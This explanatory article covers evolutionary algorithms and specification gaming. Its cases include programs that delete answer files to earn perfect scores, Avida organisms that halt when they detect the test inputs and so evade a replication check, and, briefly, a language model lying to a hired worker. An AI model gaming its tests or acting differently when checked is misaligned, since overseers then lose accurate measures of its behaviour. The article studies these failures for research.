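# Simple exploits found by evolutionary algorithms in games and simulations

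## How evolutionary algorithms search

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search method that imitates natural selection. It starts with a set of candidate solutions, scores each one, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats this for many rounds. Engineers have used such algorithms to design antennas and electronic circuits, and researchers use them to train programs that play video games or control simulated robots. For decades, these algorithms have also found unintended shortcuts to high scores, called exploits. In one well-known case, simulated creatures that were supposed to walk grew tall and fell over, because falling was fast.

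Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, trace the idea of evolutionary algorithms to the 1950s. In the 1960s Fogel and Holland in the United States, and Rechenberg and Schwefel in Germany, each worked out a version, and the versions developed separately for about 15 years. The versions share a vocabulary. The *genome* is the data that encodes one candidate: a string of bits, a list of numbers or a whole program. The *population* is the current set of genomes. *Mutation* changes a genome at random, usually slightly, and *recombination*, or *crossover*, builds a new genome from pieces of two parents. The *fitness function* scores each candidate, and *selection* uses the scores to choose which genomes to copy. According to Eiben and Schoenauer, computing fitness accounts for 99 per cent of the total computation in most real problems, since scoring one candidate may require a complete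 robot trial or game.

### One generation by hand

A simple example is a toy robot that acts for six time steps. Its genome has six bits, one for each time step, where a 1 makes the robot step forward and a 0 makes it stand still. The experimenter wants a robot that walks as far as it can, so the fitness function counts the steps forward, which equals the number of 1s. A population of four random genomes might be 010010 (score 2), 110100 (score 3), 001000 (score 1) and 101101 (score 4), with an average score of 2.5.

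Selection comes next. An older rule, roulette-wheel selection, gives each genome a chance in proportion to its score, so 101101 would have a 40 per cent chance at each draw. Tournament selection, which is more common today, draws a few genomes at random and takes the best. If each tournament has two different genomes, 101101 wins half the time on average and 001000 never wins. In this example, four tournaments select 101101 twice, 110100 once and 010010 once.

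The algorithm pairs these parents, cuts both members of each pair at the same random place and swaps the tails. It then flips each bit with a probability of one in twelve, an average of two flips across the 24 bits.

| Parents | Cut after | Child | After mutation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101101 and 110100 | bit 3 | 101100 | 001100 | 2 |
| 101101 and 110100 | bit 3 | 110101 | 111101 | 5 |
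| 101101 and 010010 | bit 2 | 100010 | 100010 | 2 |
| 101101 and 010010 | bit 2 | 011101 | 011101 | 4 |

The four children replace the four parents, and the loop starts again. The average score has risen from 2.5 to 3.25 and the best from 4 to 5, even though the mutations were random and one of the two lowered a score. Each copy of 111101 now has about a 5 per cent chance of mutating into the perfect 111111, and eventually one will.

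### Evolution strategies

Many candidates are better described by a list of numbers than by bits. A neural network, for example, is a set of simple computing units whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, and the list of weights can serve as its genome. An evolution strategy searches over such lists by adding random noise to them. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used a plain version from the 1970s to train networks with about 1.7 million weights to play Atari video games. In each round their algorithm made 798 noisy copies of the current network, played one game with each, and sorted the copies by game score. It then computed the next network from the best 50:

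θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + σ (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here θₜ is the list of the network's weights in round t, and θₜ₊₁ is the list for the next round. Each noisy copy equals θₜ + σε, where the noise vector ε is a list of random numbers as long as θ and the step size σ sets how large the noise is. The noise vectors are numbered by score, so ε₁ belongs to the best copy, ε₂ to the runner-up, and so on. The numbers w₁ to w₅₀ set how much each of the top 50 noise vectors counts. Chrabaszcz and colleagues set wᵢ in proportion to log(50.5) − log(i) and scaled these numbers to add up to 1. The best vector then gets about 8 per cent of the total, the fiftieth about 0.02 per cent, and the other 748 nothing, so the new network combines only the random changes from the 50 best copies.

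*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) used a variant that sums all the noise vectors, each weighted by its score or rank. This method is close to hill climbing because the weighted sum estimates the direction in which the average score rises fastest.

Some evolution strategies can improve the parent even when every candidate scores worse than it does. Rechenberg's original strategy could not, because it compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better one. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) tuned language models of seven billion parameters with only 30 noisy copies per round, and found long stretches in which all 30 scored worse than their parent while the parent kept improving. Their variant weights each noise vector by how far its score lies above or below the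 round's average, so a copy that did badly pushes the parent the other way. In a space with billions of dimensions, random noise vectors all have nearly the same length, so each copy loses roughly the same amount by moving away from the parent. The remaining differences in score depend on direction. Averaging over N copies preserves the uphill part of the change and shrinks the sideways part by a factor of √N.

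A population of 30 was surprisingly small. Qiu, Gan and colleagues, who introduced the approach in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), note that earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for models a thousand times smaller. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) instead makes very large populations practical by using a form of noise that takes less computation.

### Genetic programming

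In genetic programming, the genome is a computer program. *Kozax* (2025), which presents a software library for the method, describes the program's usual form as a tree with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. The expression (x + y) × 3 is a tree with × at the top, a branch for x + y on one side and the number 3 on the other. Crossover replaces a branch of one tree with a branch from another. For example, replacing x + y in this tree with y ÷ 2 from the tree x − (y ÷ 2) gives (y ÷ 2) × 3. Mutation might change the × to a minus sign or replace a whole branch with a random new one.

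The algorithm scores a program by running it on test cases and measuring how close its outputs are to the correct ones. Random program trees often contain invalid operations such as division by zero. Designers commonly make division by zero return a harmless value, often 1, so that every program produces an output. Programs can also grow over the generations, or shrink to a single constant if that constant scores well.

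### Quality-diversity search

Most evolutionary algorithms settle on one kind of solution, which may be only a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it but better solutions exist elsewhere. Quality-diversity search is less likely to get stuck this way because it keeps the best candidate of each behavioural type. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains its best-known method, MAP-Elites, using the example of robot design.

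The user chooses a score, say speed, and a few features of interest, say height and weight. The algorithm divides each feature into intervals, which gives a grid with one cell for every combination, and places a batch of random robots in the matching cells. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a changed copy of the genome there, and tests the resulting robot for speed, height and weight. The new robot goes into the cell that matches its height and weight if that cell is empty, or replaces the robot already there if that robot is slower.

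A slow, heavy robot therefore survives until the search finds a faster robot of the same build, however fast the light ones become. Keeping it is useful because a mutated copy of a heavy robot may be a good light one. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching all the cells together found better candidates for each cell than searching each cell separately. Some cells stay empty, either because no such robot can exist or because the search never found one.

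### Selection without a score

All these algorithms depend on a score that an experimenter wrote. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares them to horse breeding. A breeder chooses which horses mate in the hope of faster or smaller foals, and a fitness function automates that choice. The paper contrasts this with open-ended selection, which has no target or explicit fitness function. Instead, programs compete for memory and processor time, and the ones that get copied leave descendants.

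The classic case of evolution without a preset score is Tierra, a virtual computer built by the biologist Thomas Ray. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes seeding its memory, which had room for about 60,000 instructions, with one 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Random errors altered the copies. Parasites appeared, which reproduced at the expense of other programs, then programs immune to the parasites, then parasites that overcame the immunity. Ray argues that selection by preset criteria "can never be as creative as natural selection", because the organisms cannot invent their own fitness functions. This understates score-based search, which has often surprised its users, but the distinction is real. Avida, a later platform, combines the two approaches. Its programs compete to replicate, and a program that solves a task earns extra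 processor time, which speeds up its copying.

Ray wrote the first self-copying program by hand. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2024) showed that such programs can arise from random code with no fitness function. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added a task to a similar world. They filled it with about half a million random programs of 32 bytes each. When two programs meet, the system joins their code end to end, runs it, and splits the result back into two. The system never copies a program, so any copying has to come from the code itself. A program that correctly evaluates a given polynomial always gets a chance to interact, while one that fails gets it 30 per cent of the time, so solving the task helps a program only if it leads to more copies. The first self-copiers to spread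 needed all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks fell as they displaced programs that could calculate. That number recovered once a more compact self-copier, with bytes to spare, took over.

### Simulators, policies and reinforcement learning

When the candidates are robots, their scores usually come from a physics simulator, a program that advances an artificial world in small jumps of time. At each step MuJoCo, a simulator common in robotics research, computes accelerations from the current state of the world and the current control signals, then moves the state and the clock forward by one time step. DART's *Numerical Methods Primer* spells out the order of work in another simulator:

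- new velocity = old velocity + time step × acceleration
- correct the velocities for contacts, so that solid bodies do not sink into each other
- new position = old position + time step × new velocity

This is a form of the Euler method, which treats velocity as constant within each time step. With a step of a hundredth of a second, a foot moving at 5 metres per second jumps 5 centimetres at a time, and the simulator computes nothing in between.

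The control signals come from a *policy*, the rule an agent uses to turn observations into actions. In the Atari experiments of Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the policy was the neural network, which took in the last four processed screen images and returned a joystick movement.

*Reinforcement learning* also trains a policy by trial and error, but it typically works on a single agent and adjusts the agent's choices by the rewards that follow them. Salimans and colleagues distinguish it from evolution strategies by where the randomness enters. A standard reinforcement learner varies its actions from moment to moment and makes the ones that preceded high reward more likely. An evolution strategy varies the network's weights, keeps them fixed for a whole game, and receives only the total score.

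### What selection depends on

Eiben and Schoenauer remark that the fitness function, which produces that single number, is very often the only information about the problem in an evolutionary algorithm. Mouret and Clune call such methods "black box" optimisation, meaning that the algorithm receives a candidate's score but has no access to how the evaluation produced it.

In the six-bit example, the experimenter wanted a robot that walks, but the algorithm had only four strings of bits and their four scores. Suppose a fault in the scoring program gave 000000, the robot that never moves, a score of 100. Once that genome appeared, it would win every tournament except those against its own copies, and it would spread by the same steps as 111101. The experimenter's purpose affects the search only by shaping the fitness function when someone writes it. A genome that scores 5 through an error is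 as likely to leave copies as one that scores 5 by walking.

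## What counts as an exploit, and how the cases were collected

An exploit is a strategy that scores well because of a feature of the score, the simulation or an opponent that the designer overlooked or did not mean to reward. Correcting that feature would remove the advantage. If a robot walks well in a faulty simulator without triggering the fault, its gait is not an exploit.

### The score, the simulation and the opponent

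The toy robot with the six-bit genome can illustrate all three targets. Suppose a wall stands in front of it. The fitness function counts the 1s, which stand for steps, so the genome 111111 still earns six points even though the wall keeps the robot from moving forward. The simulated world works correctly, but the score no longer measures distance.

An exploit can also come from a fault in the simulator, even when the score is sound. Suppose the experimenter measures true distance, but an arithmetic error in the simulator moves the robot three squares whenever a step follows a pause. A robot with the genome 010101 then travels nine squares and beats one with 111111, which travels six.

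As an example of exploiting the opponent, suppose a robot's score is the number of races it wins against a rival program that waits for the other robot to move first. The genome 000001 would lose to a rival that simply walked, but it wins every race against this one by taking a single step at the very end, when the rival has no time left to respond.

The creatures that fell over instead of walking exploited the score rather than a physics bug, since a falling tower is fast under correct physics too. An evolved player of the Atari game Q*bert scored nearly a million points by exploiting a bug. Lehman and colleagues report that an evolved tic-tac-toe player won a 1997 student tournament by requesting moves so far away that rival programs ran out of memory and crashed.

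The simplest way to identify the target is to correct one component at a time and run the same strategy again, but this does not always give a single answer. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) separate flawed rewards from flawed environments partly by how the original researchers fixed them, and they call the boundary fuzzy. In one case, agents learning to fight battles in the computer game StarCraft II ran out of the area in which they controlled their units, and the game's built-in program took over and fought well for them. The original researchers changed the rule at the edge of that area, so Dharna and colleagues class the case as a flaw in the environment. If the original researchers had deducted points for the handover instead, the same behaviour would have counted as a flaw in the reward. The distinction is even less clear in video games because the same program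 often runs the world and keeps the score.

The most common name for such behaviour is specification gaming, though it is also called reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. It counts the training environment as part of the specification, so exploiting simulator bugs also qualifies. A designer who relies on a faulty simulator has made a false assumption about its physics, usually without noticing.

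Exploits are harder to define in games against opponents, because good players win by using a rival's weaknesses, and winning is usually what the designer asked for. Dharna and colleagues treat the huge bets of Libratus, a poker program that beat top professionals in 2017, as superhuman play rather than reward hacking. This seems right, since professionals later adopted the technique against one another. The tic-tac-toe player is different because its far-off moves won only against programs with a particular flaw in how they used memory.

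### What an exploit is not

An exploit differs from three other outcomes that can also surprise or disappoint an experimenter.

| Outcome | Score in training | Does what the designer wanted? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | High | Usually not | The score, simulation or opponent had a gap |
| Valid surprise | High | Yes, by an unexpected route | Nothing |
| Poor solution | Low | No | The search fell short |
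| Wrong goal learned | High | In training, but not elsewhere | Training did not separate two goals |

A surprising but valid solution can look like an exploit at first. Lehman and colleagues describe how Babak Hodjat tested a genetic programming system on the multiplexer problem, in which a program has to learn which of several input signals to pass on. The system returned a program that seemed to have too few rules to do the job. The experimenters suspected a fault in the fitness calculation, so they tested the program on every possible case, and it passed them all. It needed so few rules because it used the order in which the system evaluated them as part of its logic. The exhaustive test showed that the solution was valid, but few tasks are small enough to test this way.

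A poor solution is easier to recognise. The genome 101101 takes four of six steps, so its score of 4 is correct. The experimenter may need a longer search or a better algorithm, but has no reason to distrust the score.

A policy can also learn the wrong goal under a correct reward. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) call this goal misgeneralisation in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. In their example, a reinforcement learning agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it did well in training by following an expert agent that did so. After training, the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, and the learner followed it too, despite collecting penalties. During training, following the expert had earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in the right order.

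Some evolutionary cases lie close to this border. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to learn which foods were poisonous, but food and poison always alternated, and the best networks ignored the food and alternated between eating and refusing. They too behaved correctly in training and would have failed after a change. However, the designers in Shah and colleagues' example knew that the expert's guidance was useful during training, whereas Ellefsen and colleagues had overlooked the alternation, which they removed by putting the items in random order. Because of that oversight, the networks' strategy counts as an exploit under the definition used here, although a slightly different experiment could easily fall on the other side.

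### Three hard cases

The definition depends on what a designer meant, and designers rarely write that down in full. A six-legged robot that Antoine Cully and colleagues studied in 2015 clearly shows the difficulty. They wanted the robot to recover from damage within two minutes by using gaits prepared in simulation. To find these gaits, they ran MAP-Elites, which measured the share of time each foot touched the ground and kept the fastest gait for each combination of the six shares. The team expected to find no gait in which the feet never touched the ground, but the search found a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The score excluded the first few tenths of a second of each trial to measure the steady gait, so the robot's starting position did not count.

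Lehman and colleagues list this among solutions that are unexpected yet valid. Dharna and colleagues call it an exploit and compare it with a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both papers, and Clune was also one of the robot's designers, so this is hardly a dispute between rival camps. The classification depends on what foot contact was meant to measure. The team had overlooked the elbows, and an engineer using foot contact to estimate the load on each leg would rightly complain that the measure had failed. But the team wanted many different ways to move, and this one was valid for that purpose because a robot with damaged feet might need it.

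In the forced gripper case, the search got around a constraint the researchers had imposed. Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to collect ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, expecting the arm only to push the box clumsily. The search found a trajectory in which the arm pushed the box towards its own base, then swept the closed gripper fast across the table and struck the box so that the fingers sprang apart and held it. The arm could then move the box to a wide range of positions again.

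Lehman and colleagues classify this case as unintended debugging and write that it undermined the experimenters' intent. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind also includes it in her public list, *Specification Gaming Examples*. Both classifications are reasonable if the experiment was about what an arm can do without grasping. But an engineer repairing a robot with a jammed gripper would see a clever solution, at least if the same blow worked on a real robot.

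An older case shows how much the designers' intent matters. In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to guide a simulated robot arm to targets in mid-air, but a bug in their newly changed simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. Evolution took five times as long, but the arm still reached its targets by turning its elbow slowly away and whipping it back so that inertia swung the whole robot round. Like the forced gripper, this arm worked around a disabled part. But nobody had meant to disable the motor, so the arm was doing what its designers had asked despite their mistake.

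The step counter is the easiest case to defend as a legitimate solution. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms gained points for covering more of the trail and lost points for stepping off it. They could sense whether there was nutrient underneath them and which way to turn, but they could not detect the end of the trail. The researchers therefore expected the best organism to take one step too many and receive a small penalty. In one run, an organism scored perfectly because it had evolved to count its steps and stop after a fixed number, exactly where the trail ended.

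Lehman and colleagues call this solution elegant, and Grabowski's team published it as a case study in how such behaviour can evolve. Krakovna's list omits both it and the elbow walker. The experimenters were studying which behaviours evolve, so for their purpose counting was a discovery. If they had wanted organisms that could follow any trail, counting would have exploited the test's regularity, because a fixed count fails on a trail of a different length, just as the alternating networks would fail on food in random order.

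Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from gaming to desirable novelty and say there is no objective way to tell the two apart. They also note that someone testing the power of a learning algorithm can welcome the same loophole that ruins the work of someone who needs the task done. The designer's response to an unexpected solution is often better evidence of intent than the original instructions. For example, Ellefsen and colleagues changed their experiment, while Grabowski and colleagues wrote theirs up.

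### The catalogues

Most of the evolutionary cases are available today because a few researchers went looking for them. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution, received 90 submissions and selected 32 for what they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. The contributors became co-authors, which is why the paper has more than 50. The organisers then sorted the stories into four categories:

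- misspecified fitness functions, where the score rewarded something other than what the experimenter wanted
- unintended debugging, where the search took advantage of unknown faults in software or hardware
- results that exceeded the experimenters' expectations
- convergence with biology, where digital organisms evolved features resembling those of living ones

The collection therefore includes more than exploits. Only 11 of its 27 headings belong to the first two categories, and some headings cover several stories. It has no category for opponents, so the tic-tac-toe player appears under unintended debugging.

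Krakovna's list has a narrower purpose. She includes only clear hacks and leaves out solutions that are merely surprising or suboptimal. She began the list in 2018 by merging several existing ones, and has since added examples that readers submit through a form. It grew from 30 examples to about 60 in its first two years, and a copy from April 2024 has 62. Of these, 25 involve evolutionary algorithms, or 28 counting two entries for Eurisko, an early program that modified its own rules of thumb, and one for a game-playing agent that an evolution strategy trained inside a learned model of the game.

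These catalogues overlap heavily, so adding them together would count most of the evidence twice. Of the 25 evolutionary entries in *Specification Gaming Examples*, 17 also appear in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, and the list cites that collection for 14 of them. Of the other eight, three come from research papers and five from videos, blog posts and, in one case, a comment on Hacker News.

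Dharna and colleagues published their sequel in August 2026 and widened the search to all of machine learning. Its 26 accounts represent the work of more than 100 researchers. The team asked for accounts on social media and in their own networks, and approached people who had told them a good story before, "e.g., over drinks at a conference". They largely left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Only a few of the accounts involve evolutionary algorithms, including a circuit that evolved on real hardware and some recent searches in which a language model writes the candidates.

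They describe 16 of the accounts as new, meaning that the researchers involved supplied new testimony or details, though the events may be old. One of the 16 concerns CycleGAN, an image-translation system that hid data in the images it generated. Researchers published that finding in 2017, and it was already on Krakovna's list.

### How far the evidence goes

All three collections select for surprising cases. Lehman and colleagues asked for remarkable stories and kept about a third of those they received. Dharna and colleagues asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", so their call favoured exploits. Vivid cases are more likely than dull ones to reach such a collection, particularly if they are funny on video. The proportions within a catalogue are therefore a poor guide to the proportions in ordinary research.

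The catalogues also can't be used to estimate how common exploits are, because nobody has counted how many evolutionary experiments ran without one, or how many exploits went unnoticed or unreported. The 32 anecdotes could come from a field in which nearly every project meets an exploit, or from one in which very few do. In a different experiment that Lehman and colleagues recount, Richard Lenski and his team could report that digital organisms evolved the ability to compare two numbers in about half of their populations, because they had also counted the populations that failed.

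Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise in digital evolution is common, and they suspect that misspecified scores are its most frequent source. These judgements deserve some weight because they come from experienced practitioners, but the collection cannot establish either one. The survey of researchers they suggest as a next step would at least include people with nothing to report, although it would still depend on memory.

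Lehman and colleagues answer some of these worries. On memory, they argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise, and that hindsight bias, the tendency to find past events more predictable than they were, may lead readers to underrate that surprise. This is a good defence of the reported surprise, but an explanation of why a strategy worked needs other support, such as an inspection of the code or a repair that removes the behaviour. Researchers provided both kinds of support for the alternating networks. They examined how the networks worked, then solved the problem by changing the order of the food.

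The 2018 paper was written to replace word-of-mouth stories with checked accounts from the original scientists. Dharna and colleagues list the source of every account, and when they called for contributions, they promised contributors a chance to read the paper before publication. Having contributors check their own stories is not independent review, but it is much better than hearsay. Checking can also correct published stories, such as press reports that the language model GPT-4 had hired a human worker on its own initiative to solve a puzzle that keeps bots off websites. Dharna and colleagues point out that researchers had suggested hiring someone and supplied the user account, although the model made up the lie it told the worker.

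The reply about unpublished failures is the most persuasive. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers who find an exploit usually fix the fault, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version, because reviewers expect a clean account and the exploit was unrelated to the original question. Published papers therefore understate how often exploits occur. A call for anecdotes recovers some of the missing cases, but it cannot show how many remain unreported.

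The evidence for individual cases is often good. Lehman and colleagues link to videos of the falling creatures, the forced gripper, the elbow walker and the Q*bert player, so anyone can watch these strategies. The videos do not show how many other runs ended without an exploit.

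## Scores that can be earned without doing the task

The falling creatures come from work published in 1994 by Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher. He evolved bodies made of connected blocks and the networks that drove their joints, hoping the creatures would walk or crawl. He scored each creature on its average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that toppled over, and some somersaulted to travel further. Both the simulator and the scoring code worked as written. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims points visitors to a reel of outtakes showing "unexpected methods of cheating".

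### Falling instead of walking

A uniform rigid tower of height h has its centre of mass h/2 above the ground. When the tower tips over around its foot, the centre of mass lands about h/2 to one side. Over a trial of T seconds, its average speed is therefore

v = h / (2T)

With T = 10, a 20-metre tower scores 1 metre per second without taking a step. If it starts one degree off vertical and its foot does not slip, it lands after about six seconds, before the trial ends. The fall time grows with the square root of the height, so a tower with the same lean could be a little over 50 metres tall and still land in time.

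The formula also helps explain why selection favoured towers so early. Suppose, as a simplification, that a creature's score is its falling speed plus any speed it produces with its joints. In the first generation, bodies and networks are random, and almost no creature gets anywhere by moving its joints, but heights already vary. If they range from 1 to 4 metres, falling adds between 0.05 and 0.2 metres per second, and these differences largely decide which creatures enter the top fifth, the share that Sims allowed to reproduce. Each extra metre of height adds 0.05 to the score, whereas a leg may add nothing until several joints move in a workable rhythm.

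A creature that shuffled at 0.3 metres per second would outscore any falling tower under 6 metres tall but lose to a taller one. Selection for height also works against the flexible joints that walking needs, because a tower must stay stiff to fall its full length. Speed is a reasonable measure of walking when creatures differ mainly in how well they walk, but Sims's first creatures differed mainly in shape, so selection acted on shape. Economists use the name Goodhart's law for a similar effect, in which a measure becomes unreliable once people are under pressure to raise it.

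Sims fixed this by removing the stored energy before he started measuring. He ran each simulation without friction or muscle force until the creature's centre of mass had sunk to a stable minimum, and then began the trial. Without friction, the floor can't push the creature sideways, so its centre of mass drops straight down as it collapses.

After this change, creatures had to move from a resting position. Many of the successful ones were still simple. Some shuffled or hobbled, and some rocked themselves forward by wagging a limb in the air. Others crawled like inchworms, and a few hopped. In a related experiment, pairs of creatures competed for a cube, and Sims made taller creatures start further back so that they could not win by falling onto it.

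For his swimming creatures, he used a different safeguard, giving more weight to speed late in the trial so that a single push at the start would count for less. That would probably have worked less well against towers, because a tower that leans less falls later, and evolution could have adjusted the lean until the fall came when speed counted most.

### A repaired score that failed again

Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures, in a different simulator, to jump as high as possible. He first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but occasionally the winner was a tall tower that never moved.

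A tower did not need to be very tall to outscore a jumping creature. If a creature 15 centimetres tall has its centre of gravity halfway up, a jump of 7 centimetres raises its centre of gravity to 14.5 centimetres. A uniform tower 30 centimetres tall has its centre of gravity at 15 centimetres, so it scores higher without moving. The score combined the height a creature started with and the height it gained, but Krcah cared only about the height gained.

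In the next experiments, he therefore picked the block that started closest to the ground and measured how high above the ground it later rose. A motionless tower now scored almost nothing. But some very tall creatures appeared with scores nearly ten times as high as before, and Krcah found out why only by watching them. Each had a head made of a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and turned over, so that the foot swung high into the air, and a longer pole gave a higher score. This is physically easy because a heavy head that drops a metre releases far more energy than it takes to lift a light foot by the same distance.

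The second score failed because it tracked one particular block. A creature has jumped when every part of it is off the ground, so the score should measure the height of whichever part is lowest at each moment. The tower and the somersaulting pole would then earn nothing while any part of them touched the floor. Sims had scored jumping this way, but his jumpers exploited a bug in how his simulator handled collisions.

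Krcah's first repair was sensible and stopped the exploit he had seen. But it also introduced a new score with its own weaknesses, which he had no reason to notice until a creature exploited one. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch their evolved solutions regularly, and this case supports that advice because a tenfold improvement looked like success from the numbers alone.

### Programs that pass their tests

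Software tests leave gaps similar to those left by a word such as "jump", though they seem more exact. GenProg is a genetic programming system that repairs faulty programs by deleting, copying and reordering code they already contain. Its fitness function counts how many test cases a candidate passes, and the search succeeds when one passes them all. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by GenProg's creators, explains that tests are by nature partial. Some program can always pass them without meeting the full specification, which nobody has written down.

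In the best-known example, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used GenProg to repair a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the output numbers were in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. A typical check for order looks for a number followed by a smaller one, and an empty list contains no such pair. The tests didn't check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, which sorting also requires. Weimer reports in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* that more tests produced a better repair.

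Something similar had happened when his team first tried the system. One of the programs was a small web server with a security hole in how it handled POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. The team supplied five tests of ordinary behaviour, such as fetching a page, and GenProg closed the hole by removing the POST feature. When the team added a sixth test, GenProg produced a high-quality repair. Deleting a feature is easy for GenProg, whose repairs usually change only one or two lines.

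GenProg's score also gives its search little guidance. According to the lecture slides *Automated Program Repair*, about 99 per cent of GenProg's candidates get identical test results. A candidate that passes every test by deleting a feature therefore stands out as much as one that fixes the fault.

In another experiment, the scoring code compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs that were plainly still broken suddenly received perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and with the files missing, the scoring code gave full marks to that candidate and all its peers. The deletion therefore gave the candidate no advantage over the programs tested after it, and it removed the differences in score that selection depends on.

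A third project limited the processor time each program could use, to guard against endless loops. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which takes almost no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them. In another case, the fault was an ordinary bug. Two pieces of testing software interpreted a program's exit code differently, so a program that always crashed counted as passing.

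Lehman and colleagues report that in the cases they describe, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to programs that worked. Weimer suggests asking whether an empty program, an endless loop, or a program that always crashes could pass any given test. His examples of weak tests include two that an empty program would pass: one that accepts anything finishing within ten seconds, and one that only checks that a particular bad phrase is absent from the output.

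A repair that deletes a feature can still be acceptable. Le Goues and colleagues describe a web server that attackers could hijack through a text-replacement function. A GenProg repair might fix the vulnerability but stop the function from replacing single characters. When the team checked for such losses using 12,000 past requests, the share of responses that differed by even one byte was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An operator under attack, with no programmer available, might gladly accept that loss. But past requests are also only a partial test, and a customer might later need the missing feature.

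### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Even experts can leave a necessary constraint out of a score. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved an optical system, the arrangement of lenses in a device such as a camera or telescope. An earlier search with a different kind of algorithm had identified two families of designs as probably the best possible. The evolved design beat them by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

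Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm in geophysics to work out the structure of the ground from the echoes of controlled explosions. The score was a standard criterion in the field, based on how the waves line up. The algorithm found underground layouts with very high scores, but they were chaotic piles of angular rocks. An expert said that nobody who had worked even a little with seismic data would accept them.

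Lehman and colleagues attribute both results to knowledge that experts hold without stating it. An optical engineer would never draw a 20-metre lens, so nobody thinks to forbid one. Geologists presumably apply the wave criterion only to layouts that are already plausible, and it may distinguish good ones from bad ones quite well there. An evolutionary algorithm also tries implausible layouts, and nobody has checked whether a high score indicates a good layout among those.

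The thickness fault is the easier of the two to repair, because setting a maximum takes one line of code. Writing a formula for what real rock strata look like is much harder, even for someone who can recognise a false layout at a glance.

### Foragers that ignored the food

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved foraging networks that exploited the order in which items appeared by alternating between eating and refusing. The researchers were studying catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill when it learns a new one. They needed networks that learned during their own lifetimes, so they presented each object several times and gave a reward or punishment for eating it. To keep evolution from building the answers into the genome, they randomly chose which objects were edible in each generation.

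That precaution worked as intended, but it covered only the objects, not their order. The best networks had almost no connections or internal neurons, because they only had to react to the most recent reward by doing the opposite next time.

The shortcut could outscore real learning, because a network that learns about individual objects has to guess the first time it meets each one. If it meets eight new objects and half are poisonous, it will get four of those guesses wrong on average. A network that alternates guesses at most once, and is then right even about objects it has never met. Better learning would therefore not have replaced the trick as long as the order stayed the same.

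Once the researchers shuffled the items, alternating was correct only about half the time, no better than chance. Remembering which foods were poisonous improved scores again, so the researchers could study their original question.

### Organisms that stopped when tested

Charles Ofria had to fix one of his experiments twice. It ran in Avida, a platform where programs copy themselves and earn processor time by solving tasks. He was studying how these digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. They could become robust, so that mutations did less harm, but they could also prosper by performing more tasks and copying themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study only robustness, so he needed to keep replication rates from rising.

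In Avida, an organism's replication rate is roughly its execution speed divided by the number of instructions it runs to copy itself. Under the standard settings, completing the easiest tasks doubles the speed and completing the hardest multiplies it by 32, so gains from tasks could easily outweigh a subtler effect. Ofria set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred and run the mutant in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and kept the rest in the population.

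Replication rates held steady, then began to climb. Ofria found that the test environment supplied the same input numbers every time, whereas the inputs in the main population varied. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test numbers. According to an earlier account in Discover (2005), they stopped processing numbers instead, so they would have lost the speed bonus but could still replicate. Either way, a faster mutant would look slow in the test.

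Two ordinary mutations, with no plan behind them, would have been enough to produce the behaviour Ofria described as playing dead. The first makes an organism halt when it reads the test numbers. Those numbers seldom come up in the main population, so the change does little harm, and the mutant passes the test because it replicates no faster than its parent. A later mutation makes the organism perform a task and copy itself faster. In the test, parent and offspring both halt, so the system measures no improvement and keeps the offspring. Every further improvement in that line of descent then escapes detection in the same way.

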